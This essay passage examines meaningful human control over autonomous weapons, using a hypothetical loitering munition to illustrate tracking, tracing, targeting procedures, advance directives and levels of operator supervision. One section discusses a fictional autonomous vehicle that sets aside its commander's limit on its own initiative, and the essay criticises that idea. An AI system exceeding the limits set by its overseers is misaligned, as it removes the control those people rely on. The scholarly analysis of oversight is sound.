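When the woman uses a coin to decide, part of the decision already takes place outside her head, and an autonomous weapon takes this further. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat such a weapon, together with its interfaces and operators, as part of the mechanism through which people act. The munition is then part of how the commander acts, much as the coin is part of how the woman decides. He does not have to influence it as he would a second agent, so nobody needs to be able to order or threaten it. The argument that laws and sanctions need an addressee may be sound, but it does not apply to this kind of control.

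### Tracking and tracing

The two conditions for guidance control become two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. One of these, *tracking*, adapts the responsiveness condition. It requires the system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the final effect.

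The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which tests a belief by asking what the believer would have thought if the facts had been different. Suppose an army uses some method to find out whether children are at a target. The method tracks their presence if:

- it would report children if they were there;
- it would not report children if they were not there.

To pass this test, a weapon must respond both to the relevant facts and to the reasons those facts give people. If the commander's moral reasons changed, the weapon's behaviour would have to change with them. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature and stays still when only the humidity changes.

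Good results alone do not show that a system is tracking human reasons. Researchers once trained software to tell wolves from huskies, and it sorted new photographs correctly. But it was detecting snow, which lay behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

*Tracing* adapts ownership. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one who satisfies both of these:

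- (a) the person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
- (b) the same person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately judge them for those effects, given the role they occupy.

This person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver who crashes may be unable to drive any better by then, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink when he knew he would be driving.

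Dahl's measure of power compares what *B* does when *A* acts with what *B* does when *A* does not. Tracking compares what the system does when people have a certain reason with what it does when they lack it, and nobody has to issue a command. A weapon could track the reasons of legislators who died years ago. Control therefore depends on whose reasons the machine's behaviour follows and who understands the machine, rather than on who has power over it.

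### A launcher beside a hospital

Suppose one of the five launchers in the hypothetical square is parked beside a hospital. The commander wants launchers destroyed, but the patients give him a strong reason to spare this one. The munition cannot respond to that reason because it recognises only launchers.

A rough measure of tracking, which is not the philosophers' own, is the difference that the reason makes to the chance of a strike. If the munition strikes every launcher it flags, then

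*T* = P(strike, launcher in the open) − P(strike, launcher beside a hospital) = 0.95 − 0.95 = 0.

The commander's reason makes no difference, so tracking fails. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which applies the theory to crisis-management technology, divides tracking into two kinds. *World-tracking* means representing the relevant facts accurately enough for the task. *Reason-tracking* means responding to the values, purposes and changing instructions of the people responsible. This munition fails at both, because its software does not represent hospitals and so cannot respond to a reason that depends on the presence of one. A munition that had the hospital on its map but no rule about hospitals would fail only at reason-tracking, and engineers could fix it with a few lines of code.

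Tracing may still hold. The commander satisfies it if he knows that the munition cannot recognise hospitals and that there may be one in the square, and accepts that others will hold him responsible for the result. But he may believe that the software avoids hospitals. The engineers know that it doesn't, yet they may assume that how the army uses the weapon is the commander's concern. In that case, nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that the condition requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a nearly identical case as a *responsibility gap*, in which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for the harm.

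They doubt that commanders will easily meet part (a). They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before each deployment, including the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with IHL in that particular place, whether the staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained.

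As one repair, engineers could load a map of hospitals and block strikes near them. If the map shows 90% of the hospitals in the area, the chance of a strike beside one falls to 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, and *T* rises to 0.855. The missing 10% may well be field hospitals, which open and move with the fighting. A receiver would let the operator add those. Tracing needs a different repair, which is clear training for the commander on what the munition cannot detect.

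The commander could also send the munition somewhere else. The two philosophers note that designers can improve tracking by changing the surroundings, for instance by giving driverless cars a separate lane if they cope badly with cyclists. An army cannot control where enemy launchers go, but it can confine the munition to open country where nobody is treating patients. This does not improve the munition's own ability to detect medical care, and its own *T* is still zero. If any system tracks the reason, it is the larger one that includes the commander, who would have picked another square if this one had held a hospital.

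"System" does have this wide sense in the account. This makes the account more practical, since careful planning can make up for crude software, but it also makes responsiveness depend on timing. The commander can respond only to hospitals that he knows about when he chooses the square. If medics put up tents twenty minutes after launch, neither he nor the munition can respond to them.

### Near and distant reasons

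People have many reasons at once for a single movement of a machine. A driver turns right to leave the motorway, to get home, and to be rested for work tomorrow. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank such reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. An intention to brake now is *proximal* (near), a plan to get home safely is more *distal* (distant), and a society's traffic laws are more distal still. Distal reasons usually come earlier and are more complex, and they work through more proximal ones. Only the order of the reasons matters, so a rover on Mars that obeys a steering command fourteen minutes later still follows a proximal reason.

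Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. The car tracked the driver's near reasons well, since it would have slowed if he had pressed the brake. But it did not track his plan to arrive safely, because it failed to detect the lorry and did not stop safely when he ignored its warnings. They conclude that more automation can increase meaningful human control if it makes the system respond better to distant reasons.

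A loitering munition without a data link is the reverse of the Tesla example. After launch, it does not respond to any of the operator's immediate reasons, but it does follow the commander's plan to destroy launchers. If it has a map of hospitals to avoid, it also follows a small part of international humanitarian law (IHL).

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) build on the scale for software agents, such as one that answers a professor's correspondence all day. Checking each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, so they propose that its user exercise control in advance through a *normative agenda* of rules, constraints, values, and conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back. After each run, the user inspects what happened and revises the agenda. They explain that the agenda has to be so explicit because training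 and conversation, through which a human subordinate picks up an organisation's distant reasons, are not reliable ways to convey them to an AI agent. Nor can a manager rely on asking the agent whether it sees why something matters, as he could with a person.

An agenda for the munition might include an instruction to hold fire and consult the operator whenever a large unmapped building stands within 200 metres of a launcher. Without a communications link, the munition cannot consult anyone, so the instruction would have to be simply to hold fire. The enemy might soon learn to protect launchers by parking them beside such buildings.

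### Planning and design together

Steven Umbrello, a philosopher of technology, thinks that discussions of tracking and tracing pay too little attention to how armies plan attacks. He distinguishes two levels of control. At the *design* level, engineers build a weapon that responds to the relevant reasons and that somebody understands. At the *operational* level, military planning limits the decisions left to any weapon or pilot.

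For the operational level, Umbrello relies on Merel Ekelhof's description of an air strike on a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives the target's coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians and a choice of munitions. The pilot flies to the point from which the bomb can reach the compound, a computer suggests when to release it, and satellite navigation guides it to the target, which the pilot never sees. If anyone has meaningful control here, the organisation that planned the attack has more of it than the pilot. Umbrello argues that an autonomous weapon inside the same process would be similarly constrained, and that once both levels are properly controlled, even "full" autonomy is unproblematic.

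The comparison is fair to pilots, who often decide less than the public imagines. But Ekelhof's planners knew which compound they were attacking and could estimate the harm around it. The loitering munition finds its own launchers, so its planners have to estimate the harm around every place in a hundred square kilometres where a launcher might be. They could easily miss the hospital. Umbrello grants that changing engagements are harder than preplanned ones, though he has mainly ground robots in mind. The same difficulty applies to anything that searches, including in the air, and it is greatest for the weapons that this debate is about. (Verdiesen and her co-authors thought the debate still too narrow in another respect, since it left out the institutions that govern such planning.)

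Engineers need something more concrete than either level. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derive four properties from tracking and tracing. Their examples are automated cars and software that screens job applicants, but the properties also apply to weapons.

| Property | What it could mean for the munition |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it ought to operate | A written rule that nobody sends it where hospitals or refugees are likely |
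| People and machine have appropriate and mutually compatible representations | The commander knows that "launcher" means an outline and a heat pattern to the software, and that "hospital" means nothing to it |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | An operator without a link does not answer for tents that go up after launch |
| Explicit links connect the machine's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | A record connects each strike to the profile, map and boundary, and to whoever approved them |

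The domain in the top row adapts an idea from the car industry, where an *operational design domain* is the set of roads, weather and traffic for which engineers designed an automated car. That covers what a system can do, and the group adds what it ought to do. Their example is a hammer, which can injure a person as well as drive a nail. A munition may likewise be technically able to search a town where no one should use it. In the hospital case, the property about representations would probably do the most good for the least money, since it might need only an accurate manual and a commander who has read it.

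### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons the system should respond to. The reasons must be human, but they may be those of a designer, a legislator or a policymaker instead of the operator's. Choosing among them means choosing the norms the system should follow, and people who accept the theory can still disagree about that. Baum and colleagues observed in 2026 that the substance of meaningful control depends on whose reasons are chosen.

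Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a simple rule under which a system follows a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one. In their story, a tired driver passes a crash and wants to keep going, but his car pulls over because the law obliges him to help. A munition built this way would not strike beside a hospital when the law forbade it, even if the commander wanted it to.

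The rule works badly when the nearest person has the best information. An operator watching by video link might see an ambulance draw up beside the launcher and want to abort. Her near intention conflicts with the commander's more distant plan to destroy the launcher, so the munition would continue its attack unless its software also contained a legal rule covering ambulances. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow for other policies, including ones that favour nearer reasons. For weapons, it would be safer to require support at every level for an attack but let a reason at any level stop it. However, an enemy who gained access to the link could then stop the attack too.

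Herman Veluwenkamp, a philosopher who also worked on the four properties, raises a subtler problem. "Reason" can mean what moves a person to act, or what really counts in favour of acting. If the commander mistakes the hospital for an empty warehouse, the considerations that move him favour a strike, but the patients inside count against it. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern the considerations that really count. Fischer and Ravizza's theory is meant to explain why an addict lacks control, and an addict has plenty of motivation but cannot act on his good reasons to stop.

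But a good reason may not belong to anyone in particular. On many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, the lives of patients in a hospital give the commander, the engineer and the enemy the same reason to spare it. A munition that spares the hospital then follows everyone's reasons equally, so we cannot tell from its behavior who controls it. Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracing alone determine who is responsible. This seems right, though it gives tracking a smaller role in the theory. Tracking would then describe a weapon that behaves well, and the weapon's connection to any particular human would depend entirely on tracing.

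### The criminal commander

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard meaningful human control as necessary for a system to be morally acceptable, but not sufficient. They accept that a weapon is under such control even when a commander knows it cannot comply with IHL and uses it to gain an advantage from an unlawful attack. The weapon does exactly what she wants, tracking her reasons even though they are bad, and she understands both the weapon and her own position.

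It would be perverse to deny that a commander who uses an autonomous weapon to attack a hospital is in control of the weapon, since the worst users could then claim that nobody had been in control. But this verdict is somewhat hard to square with the theory, which requires a system to respond to the moral reasons *relevant in the circumstances*. The lives of patients are surely relevant to an attack on a hospital, so the verdict holds only if the commander's own aims determine what is relevant. Veluwenkamp's reading would apparently reverse the verdict, because the commander has no good reason for the attack and so the weapon tracks none.

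The reply also implies that a treaty requiring only meaningful human control in this sense would not prohibit her attack. The prohibition would have to come from IHL.

### Measuring it before use

A weapon that must be "demonstrably" responsive has to pass some test. *CARE Drive* (2026) presents such a test for driving models that process both images and language. It checks whether a model's decisions respond systematically to explicit human reasons, using only the model's inputs and outputs.

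Engineers could test the munition on pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in whether a hospital stands beside the launcher. If the munition holds fire in all of 100 hospital scenes, the true rate of wrongful strikes could still be close to 3%, because at that rate 100 clean results would happen about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 hospital scenes without an error.

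Those scenes would also have to vary in everything except the hospital. If every simulated hospital had a large car park, the software might have learned to avoid car parks, as the other program learned to look for snow. The figure would also hold only for places that resemble the simulation, and an enemy has good reason to make the battlefield look different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that software can be probabilistic and that someone must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose, but they do not propose one for weapons.

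*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports on a 2025 study that applied tracking and tracing in interviews with 103 drivers who had used Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features. The interviews revealed gaps between what drivers expected and what the car did, and drivers did not follow the operating rules consistently. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares questionnaire answers from drivers of partially automated cars with measurements of their behaviour.

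These methods suit a machine that people use every day and watch while it works. The operator of a munition without a communications link may never learn what it hit, so cannot report unexpected behavior. Tracing is easier to examine in advance. An army could show its commanders a few dozen scenes, ask what the munition would do in each, and compare their answers with what it does in simulation. A commander who wrongly expected it to spare the hospital would fail part (a) during training, before the mistake could harm anyone.

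### Responsiveness without a way to intervene

Critics such as the robotics scholar Peter Asaro hold that meaningful control requires a person to make a "near-time decision" about each attack. Mark Roorda has argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before deployment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, writing that control in the morally relevant sense does not require a person to be close to the effect in space or time. But they shared the critics' concerns about the robots of 2018, which they judged unable to track the relevant reasons if left to start attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings. They also doubted that existing procedures would be enough for future weapons.

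The principle that control is responsiveness to human reasons is harder to accept for a munition in flight. If nobody can communicate with the munition, the operator has no control over it on Leveson's conditions, even if it spares every hospital by itself. Calling this control seems to confuse the munition's good behaviour with the operator's control over it.

The answer lies in the theory's own definition. An order to cease fire that arrives after launch gives the commander an overwhelming reason to stop, and a munition without a receiver fails to track that reason, however reliably it avoids hospitals. Tracking therefore already requires some power to intervene whenever people may acquire relevant reasons that nobody built into the weapon. This requirement grows with the length of the mission, because reasons have little time to change while a ship's gun fires for a few seconds but much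 more during an hour's search. Responsiveness without a communication link should count as control only over what people foresaw.

Work published in 2026 is divided on this point. Baum and colleagues present control in advance as a complement to intervention, which their agenda's hand-over conditions are meant to trigger. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* is stricter and attributes control to a role only if it has an effective path to intervene. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command" for military robots, arguing that it is paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then restrict them to meet a requirement of control. "Command" fairly describes setting a purpose and leaving the means to someone else, but it also suggests a subordinate who understands the purpose, and the weapons known to be in use have no such understanding.

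*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) distinguishes people who want control over the system from those who only want the system to preserve human intent, and argues that both aims require a minimum of human agency in the process leading to a strike. It also finds growing agreement that people may exercise their judgment before deployment, which is their only opportunity if the munition has no communications link.

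## Orders and limits set before launch

When a munition has no communications link, people have to make every decision about it before launch. Some writers find this less alarming than it sounds, because armies have long exercised most of their control over weapons then. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that IHL requires attacks to have lawful effects, but that no rule requires the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians or weigh proportionality. In Roorda's view, people can secure lawful effects by deciding when and how to use a weapon whose abilities they know. Heather Roff makes a related point in a commentary for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. She writes that the earliest proposals for meaningful human control did not demand physical control over the weapon, and she takes control to mean the whole set of structures that people create to manage war.

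### Command and control

The military phrase "command and control" joins two different ideas. Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two Canadian defence researchers, define command as the creative expression of human will in pursuit of a mission, so only a person can command. They define control as the structures and processes that commanders devise to support that will and to manage risk. These include rules of engagement, radio procedures and software settings.

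Australian doctrine, which *Meaningful Human Command* quotes, makes a similar distinction between command and control. A commander has authority, responsibility and accountability, makes decisions, and leads. Control is a narrower authority over part of what other organisations do, and mostly concerns carrying out orders.

In a 2006 book, David Alberts and Richard Hayes divide command and control into four functions: establishing intent, assigning roles and relationships, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. A commander whose munition has no communications link can carry out the first three before launch, but cannot monitor progress until somebody inspects the damage.

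### From political guidance to a strike

A good deal happens before anyone releases a weapon. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, describes the process from doctrine, from exercises she attended, and from interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. NATO's governing body, the North Atlantic Council, sets the political goals and approves broad sets of targets. It may also name urgent ones, which according to Roorda can include mobile rocket launchers. A joint force commander then runs the campaign through a cycle of six phases. For the five missile launchers in the invented example, they might look like this:

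1. *Commander's goals.* The staff turn a general aim, such as protecting a port from missiles, into concrete tasks, such as destroying the launchers within range of it.
2. *Target development.* Analysts study the enemy's launchers and work out which matter most. Others check the intelligence and the law, then nominate targets and rank them.
3. *Capabilities analysis.* Specialists compare ways of achieving the effect, and discard any that would cause excessive civilian harm. Here someone should ask whether a loitering munition is suitable at all.
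4. *Assignment.* The commander matches a weapon and a unit to the task and passes on any restrictions.
5. *Mission planning and execution.* The unit repeats much of this work in more detail, chooses the time and the search area, and launches.
6. *Assessment.* The staff find out what the strike did and use the answer in the next cycle.

In practice the phases overlap, and staff often return to an earlier one. Ekelhof suggests that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90% of targeting, although the debate on autonomous weapons has focused on operators.

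According to Roorda, the commander sets looser or tighter restrictions at assignment, depending on how far he trusts the unit to comply with the law during the attack. By that logic, a munition that can check nothing beyond its target profile should get the tightest restrictions.

### Does anyone have enough control?

Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on an ICRC blog, she returns to the pilot who bombs a compound through cloud. The pilot gathers no intelligence about the target and does no legal analysis, because intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already done both. They may have approved the target before anyone considered which weapon to use. She thinks that whether the pilot has meaningful control may be the wrong question, because it assumes that pulling the trigger is the single decisive moment, while military practice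 spreads discretion over many people. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she accordingly argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

This is a persuasive description of how air forces work, but it may not be reassuring. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study that catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems, warns that existing practice has made a reduced role for operators seem acceptable and "appropriate". The pilot's small part in the bombing might then show that human control is already weak. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) object more directly to locating human control at the planning stage, which they call the Dutch approach and consider too permissive. They also criticize the search for one formula to cover every weapon and use.

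Roorda distinguishes between targets that staff know individually, such as a certain vehicle at a certain place, and targets they know only as members of a set, such as vehicles of a certain type. Before attacking a member of a set, staff have to collect more data about it and get approval from someone with the authority to engage. NATO calls this *dynamic targeting*. When a munition searches for launchers, it collects the data itself and nobody approves the particular vehicle. Spreading control over thirty people doesn't help if none of them judges whether that vehicle is a lawful target.

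Roorda could reply that a commander approves the strikes in advance by confining the weapon to conditions in which he has good reason to expect lawful results. That is a fair answer, but it depends entirely on what he knows about those conditions, and large organisations tend to scatter such knowledge. An engineer may know that rain causes classifier errors, the operator that rain is coming, and an analyst that a market opens at noon, but the commander who orders the launch may have heard none of this.

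### Reviewing the weapon

Some of that knowledge should come from a legal review. Under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers read the specifications and test results to check, for instance, whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. They can reject it, send it back for changes, or approve it on conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* urges experts to trace human judgement through a weapon's whole life cycle, and a review is one of the few places where an army must record some of that judgement. Outsiders rarely see the result, since the protocol does not oblige states to publish it.

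A review cannot settle whether a particular attack is acceptable. Reviewers could learn the hypothetical munition's error rates from tests, but not what will be in the search area during a particular attack, so its use might be lawful on a plateau but unlawful in the next valley.

### What the commander has to know and decide

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to bring the scattered knowledge together in one person. He compared official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021, and arranged what they had in common around the "Deployer", whoever makes the final decision to use the weapon. He found five facets of control:

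- *Awareness.* The deployer understands the weapon, the surroundings and how they will affect each other, including what the enemy might do to deceive the weapon.
- *Weaponeering.* The deployer decides whether to use this weapon at all.
- *Context control.* The deployer restricts the weapon's targets, area or time, or changes the surroundings, for example by closing a road to civilian traffic.
- *Predictability.* The deployer can foresee what the weapon is likely to do.
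- *Accountability.* Others can fairly attribute the result to the deployer.

Kwik treats predictability and accountability as results of the other three. Someone who understands the weapon and has limited its use can predict its effects, and will find it hard to plead ignorance afterwards. He includes a live link to an operator in context control, with a caveat because it is the one element that some of his sources openly reject.

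He gave every source equal weight and looked for agreement, so the facets record what participants in the debate ask for. They are not evidence that commanders who satisfy them make fewer mistakes.

Kwik calls the decision whether to use a weapon the most powerful form of control that a deployer has. But soldiers make that decision about every mine they lay, and it gives them control only to the extent that they know what will follow. Kwik also holds that tight limits can compensate for a poor understanding of the weapon. This seems right up to a point, but a commander has to understand the weapon well enough to choose limits that help. A commander who does not know that it mistakes lorries carrying pipes for launchers may confine it to a small area that contains a pipe depot.

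### The same munition in a smaller area

The invented munition shows how much context control can achieve. If there are *L* launchers and *N* other vehicles in the search area, it flags on average 0.95*L* launchers and 0.02*N* other vehicles. The share of flagged vehicles that are launchers is therefore

0.95*L* / (0.95*L* + 0.02*N*).

The full square contains 5 launchers and 200 other vehicles. On average, the munition will flag 4.75 launchers and 4 other vehicles, so about 54% of the vehicles it flags (4.75 / 8.75) will be launchers. If it strikes everything it flags, nearly half its strikes will hit other vehicles.

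Suppose reconnaissance then shows that all five launchers are on a plateau of 10 square kilometres, along with 20 other vehicles. The commander orders the operator to enter the plateau as the boundary. The expected number of wrong flags falls to 0.4, and the share of flagged vehicles that are launchers rises to 4.75 / 5.15, or about 92%. To do as well in the full square, engineers would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 2% to 0.2%.

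One person's order to another has changed what the munition will hit, although nobody has altered the sensor, the profile or the threshold for a match. This is the most traditional kind of power-oriented control, and it works without any power over the munition as an agent.

The improvement comes from the reconnaissance, not from the smaller area. If the commander had picked half the square at random, it would have held on average 2.5 launchers and 100 other vehicles, and the share would still have been about 54%. Right and wrong strikes would both have fallen by half. A cap on the number of strikes works in much the same way, since it limits the total harm but leaves each strike roughly as likely to be wrong. States that write such limits into a treaty, as the experts in Geneva suggested in their December draft, may therefore get less from them than they hope unless commanders also have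 to find out what is inside the boundary.

### When conditions change after launch

The 92% figure also depends on conditions on the plateau not changing. Suppose that soon after launch, people begin to flee along a road across the plateau, at 100 vehicles an hour. The munition scans each new vehicle once. If it circles for the full hour, it will scan 120 vehicles that are not launchers, and the share of correct flags will fall to 66%.

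A time limit would have helped. The plateau is a tenth of the original square, so at the same speed the munition can search it in six minutes. Only about 10 more vehicles arrive in that time, and the share is still 89%.

Limits on area and time offer less protection against a classifier that performs worse in the field than in tests. Mud, camouflage nets, decoys or an unfamiliar make of lorry could all cause this. The table shows an illustrative case in which the rate of wrong flags rises from 2% to 10%, while the munition still flags 95% of the launchers.

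| Situation on the plateau | Other vehicles scanned | Rate of wrong flags | Expected wrong flags | Share of flagged vehicles that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the commander planned | 20 | 2% | 0.4 | 92% |
| Traffic arrives, six-minute search | 30 | 2% | 0.6 | 89% |
| Traffic arrives, one-hour search | 120 | 2% | 2.4 | 66% |
| No traffic, but a worse classifier | 20 | 10% | 2 | 70% |
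| Traffic, one-hour search and a worse classifier | 120 | 10% | 12 | 28% |

With both traffic and a worse classifier, the plateau is more dangerous for using the munition than the full square was calculated to be. The boundary is the same in every row. The percentages also don't account for who is in the vehicles, and hitting two empty army lorries is very different from hitting two cars full of people leaving their homes.

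The commander could guard against some of this by setting conditions that the munition can check for itself. It could survey the whole plateau before striking, and abort if it counts more than 40 vehicles or flags more than eight. Under the original plan it would detect 25 vehicles and flag about five, whereas in the worst case it would flag about 17. Counting doesn't require a link or any information about who the newcomers are. But if the classifier were worse and the traffic were absent, the munition would flag about seven vehicles, which is below the limit, so the strike would go ahead. The count would also miss vehicles that arrived after the survey.

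### Directives written in advance

A list of conditions like this resembles an *advance control directive*, an idea Kate Devitt proposed in a 2023 chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*. She modeled it on the advance care directive, in which people record what medical treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. She thinks commanders are in a similar position when a weapon acts too fast for anyone to follow or too rarely for anyone to stay attentive, or when a swarm does too many things at once.

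Devitt proposes that officers do the slow thinking beforehand, by working with the system during development, trials and exercises. In simulation, they could slow down a cyber countermeasure to examine each decision, or speed up a long undersea patrol enough to hold their attention. They would then authorise certain future actions in an explicit contract, which investigators could consult after an incident. Devitt writes as a philosopher and cognitive scientist and lays down no specific legal requirements. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough for such contracts to work.

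The medical comparison shows that a decision can be a person's own even if it takes effect when that person can no longer intervene. But a doctor or relative is usually there to interpret a patient's directive and may notice that the patient never had this situation in mind. Nobody can do this for a munition without a communications link. Patients also accept the consequences for themselves, whereas an omission in an advance control directive could harm the drivers on the plateau, who have accepted nothing. Such a directive would therefore have to foresee more than a medical one.

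### Can anyone command a munition?

*Meaningful Human Command*, the 2026 proposal by Adam Hepworth and three colleagues, goes further than Devitt. It builds on *mission command*, a practice with Prussian origins in which a commander explains a mission's purpose and limits and lets subordinates choose how to carry it out. Because an enemy can jam a communications link and waiting for a human causes delays, Hepworth and his colleagues want people to command while machines take over much of the control, by which they mean local execution.

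Hepworth and his colleagues ask which principles of mission command could apply to a machine. In 2020, Robert Bunker concluded that mutual trust could not, and answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and his colleagues agree about trust but change the other answers to yes, with qualifications for understanding and initiative.

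The case for the change rests largely on a story its proponents wrote themselves. In it, a driverless vehicle carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander tells it to notify him, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, the vehicle's message fails to get through, and it goes ahead anyway. The message arrives later and the commander approves. Because the story is fictional, it cannot show that a real machine would interpret a commander's intent correctly. It does make clear that initiative would involve a machine exceeding a limit because it calculates that the commander's purpose requires it.

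This initiative may be what everyone wants in an ambulance. A munition with the same initiative might lose its link, detect a launcher leaving the plateau, and follow it into the traffic because the commander wanted launchers destroyed. But the calculation that justified the attack applied only inside the boundary. A weapon's limit therefore has to hold most firmly when the link has failed, which is when the vehicle in the story set its limit aside.

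Mission command seems to presuppose a subordinate who can understand an order and refuse it. Commanders can give brief orders because the people who receive them notice when the facts no longer fit the purpose, and can object. Even an artillery crew that fires at coordinates, understands little of the plan and hardly ever refuses can ask why the coordinates fall on a village, and sometimes a crew does.

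"Meaningful human command" therefore describes the exchange between commander and operator well, since the operator might question an order, for example by asking why the boundary includes a main road. The commander directs the munition only through settings, which Pigeau and McCann would call control. The settings can be very effective if people choose them with good information, but nobody can correct them after launch unless the munition has a receiver.

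## Human supervision while the weapon operates

Suppose engineers fit the hypothetical munition with a camera and a two-way radio link. It sends the operator a picture of each vehicle it flags, waits a few seconds, and strikes unless she vetoes. This gives her ongoing control, which nobody has over a munition without a link. By Dahl's measure, her power over any single strike is complete as long as the link works, because the munition holds fire if and only if she vetoes.

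However, this describes only what a veto does, not whether she can tell when to use one. Leveson's conditions for control also require her to observe the process and have an accurate model of it, which is hard to do in a few seconds from one picture.

### Five levels of control

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) adapts a scale from research on how people supervise machines. Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wrote the paper for delegates in Geneva.

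| Level | What the software does | What the human does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not select targets | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Lists possible targets | Chooses which to attack | Acceptable if there is time to deliberate |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Selects a target and attacks unless stopped | Has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
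| 5 | Selects a target and attacks | Nothing | Unacceptable |

The operator with the camera is at level 4. Sharkey also rejects level 3, even though nothing happens there without a person's consent. His reason comes from psychology. People reason quickly and automatically about routine matters, and slowly and deliberately about difficult ones. Deliberation takes attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. People then fall back on automatic reasoning and tend to suppress doubt, accept suggestions and overlook missing evidence. An operator may see people loading rakes onto a truck and conclude that they are loading rifles. She may take a man firing a gun for a fighter when a look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf to protect his goats.

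Another problem with Level 4 is that the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. Under IHL, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. A veto with a time limit reverses this presumption, since an operator who is still in doubt when the time runs out has in effect allowed the attack.

Sharkey applies the same verdicts to every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, a 2021 article, keep his scale almost unchanged but vary the required level with the target, the setting and the way the weapon works. Their default is level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions, which the article expresses as "if-then" rules:

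- If the weapon only defends against objects such as incoming shells and missiles, a veto (level 4) may be enough.
- If people chose the target during planning, an operator may simply approve the attack (level 3) after confirming that nothing relevant has changed.
- If the targets are people or occupied vehicles, approval may also be enough in a place without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert.
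- Level 5 is ruled out, unless the limits on area and time are so tight that people have in effect made each targeting decision.

They add that loitering, learning and swarming all make a weapon less predictable and so call for level 1 or 2. The invented munition loiters and attacks occupied vehicles that nobody has chosen, so under these rules the operator would have to choose each target herself, and the ability to veto attacks would be far from enough.

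Britain made a similar demand of its Brimstone missile in 2007. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, an early version had to find its targets itself, which did not fit the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person mark the target with a laser.

Varying the level of supervision seems better than Sharkey's uniform ban, which would forbid the automatic mode of a ship's gun. But the exception for deserts depends on the desert staying empty, and people fleeing a war sometimes cross deserts. The levels also specify what an operator must do but not how much time she has. An operator who picks from a ranked list every few seconds (level 2) may exercise less judgement than one who has ten minutes to veto a single strike (level 4).

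### One operator and twenty munitions

In the full 100 square kilometres, the hypothetical munition flags 8.75 vehicles an hour on average, or about one every seven minutes. An operator with no other tasks could study each picture, ask a colleague and perhaps look at a map.

Suppose the commander sends twenty such munitions to twenty similar squares and leaves one operator to supervise them all. They produce 175 flags an hour, or one every 21 seconds on average. About 95 mark launchers and 80 mark other vehicles. The flags will arrive unevenly. If they come at random and she spends 15 seconds on each, about half the time another will arrive before she has finished.

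The level of control determines what happens to the flags she cannot get to. Suppose she takes 30 seconds over each picture, stops 90% of the wrong strikes she reviews and allows 95% of the right ones. In an hour she can review 120 flags, which leaves 55 unreviewed. The munitions do not strike those 55 vehicles if they need her approval, but they strike all of them if she has only a veto.

| In one hour | No supervision | Veto only (level 4) | Approval required (level 3) |
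|---|---|---|---|
| Flags she reviews | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Launchers struck | 95 | 92 | 62 |
| Other vehicles struck | 80 | 31 | 5 |

The operator is equally skilled and works equally hard in both supervised cases, but the munitions hit about six times as many wrong vehicles when the operator can only veto attacks as when the operator must approve them. This supports Sharkey's view that level 4 is worse than level 3. An army might still choose level 4, because the munitions hit 30 fewer launchers when approval is required.

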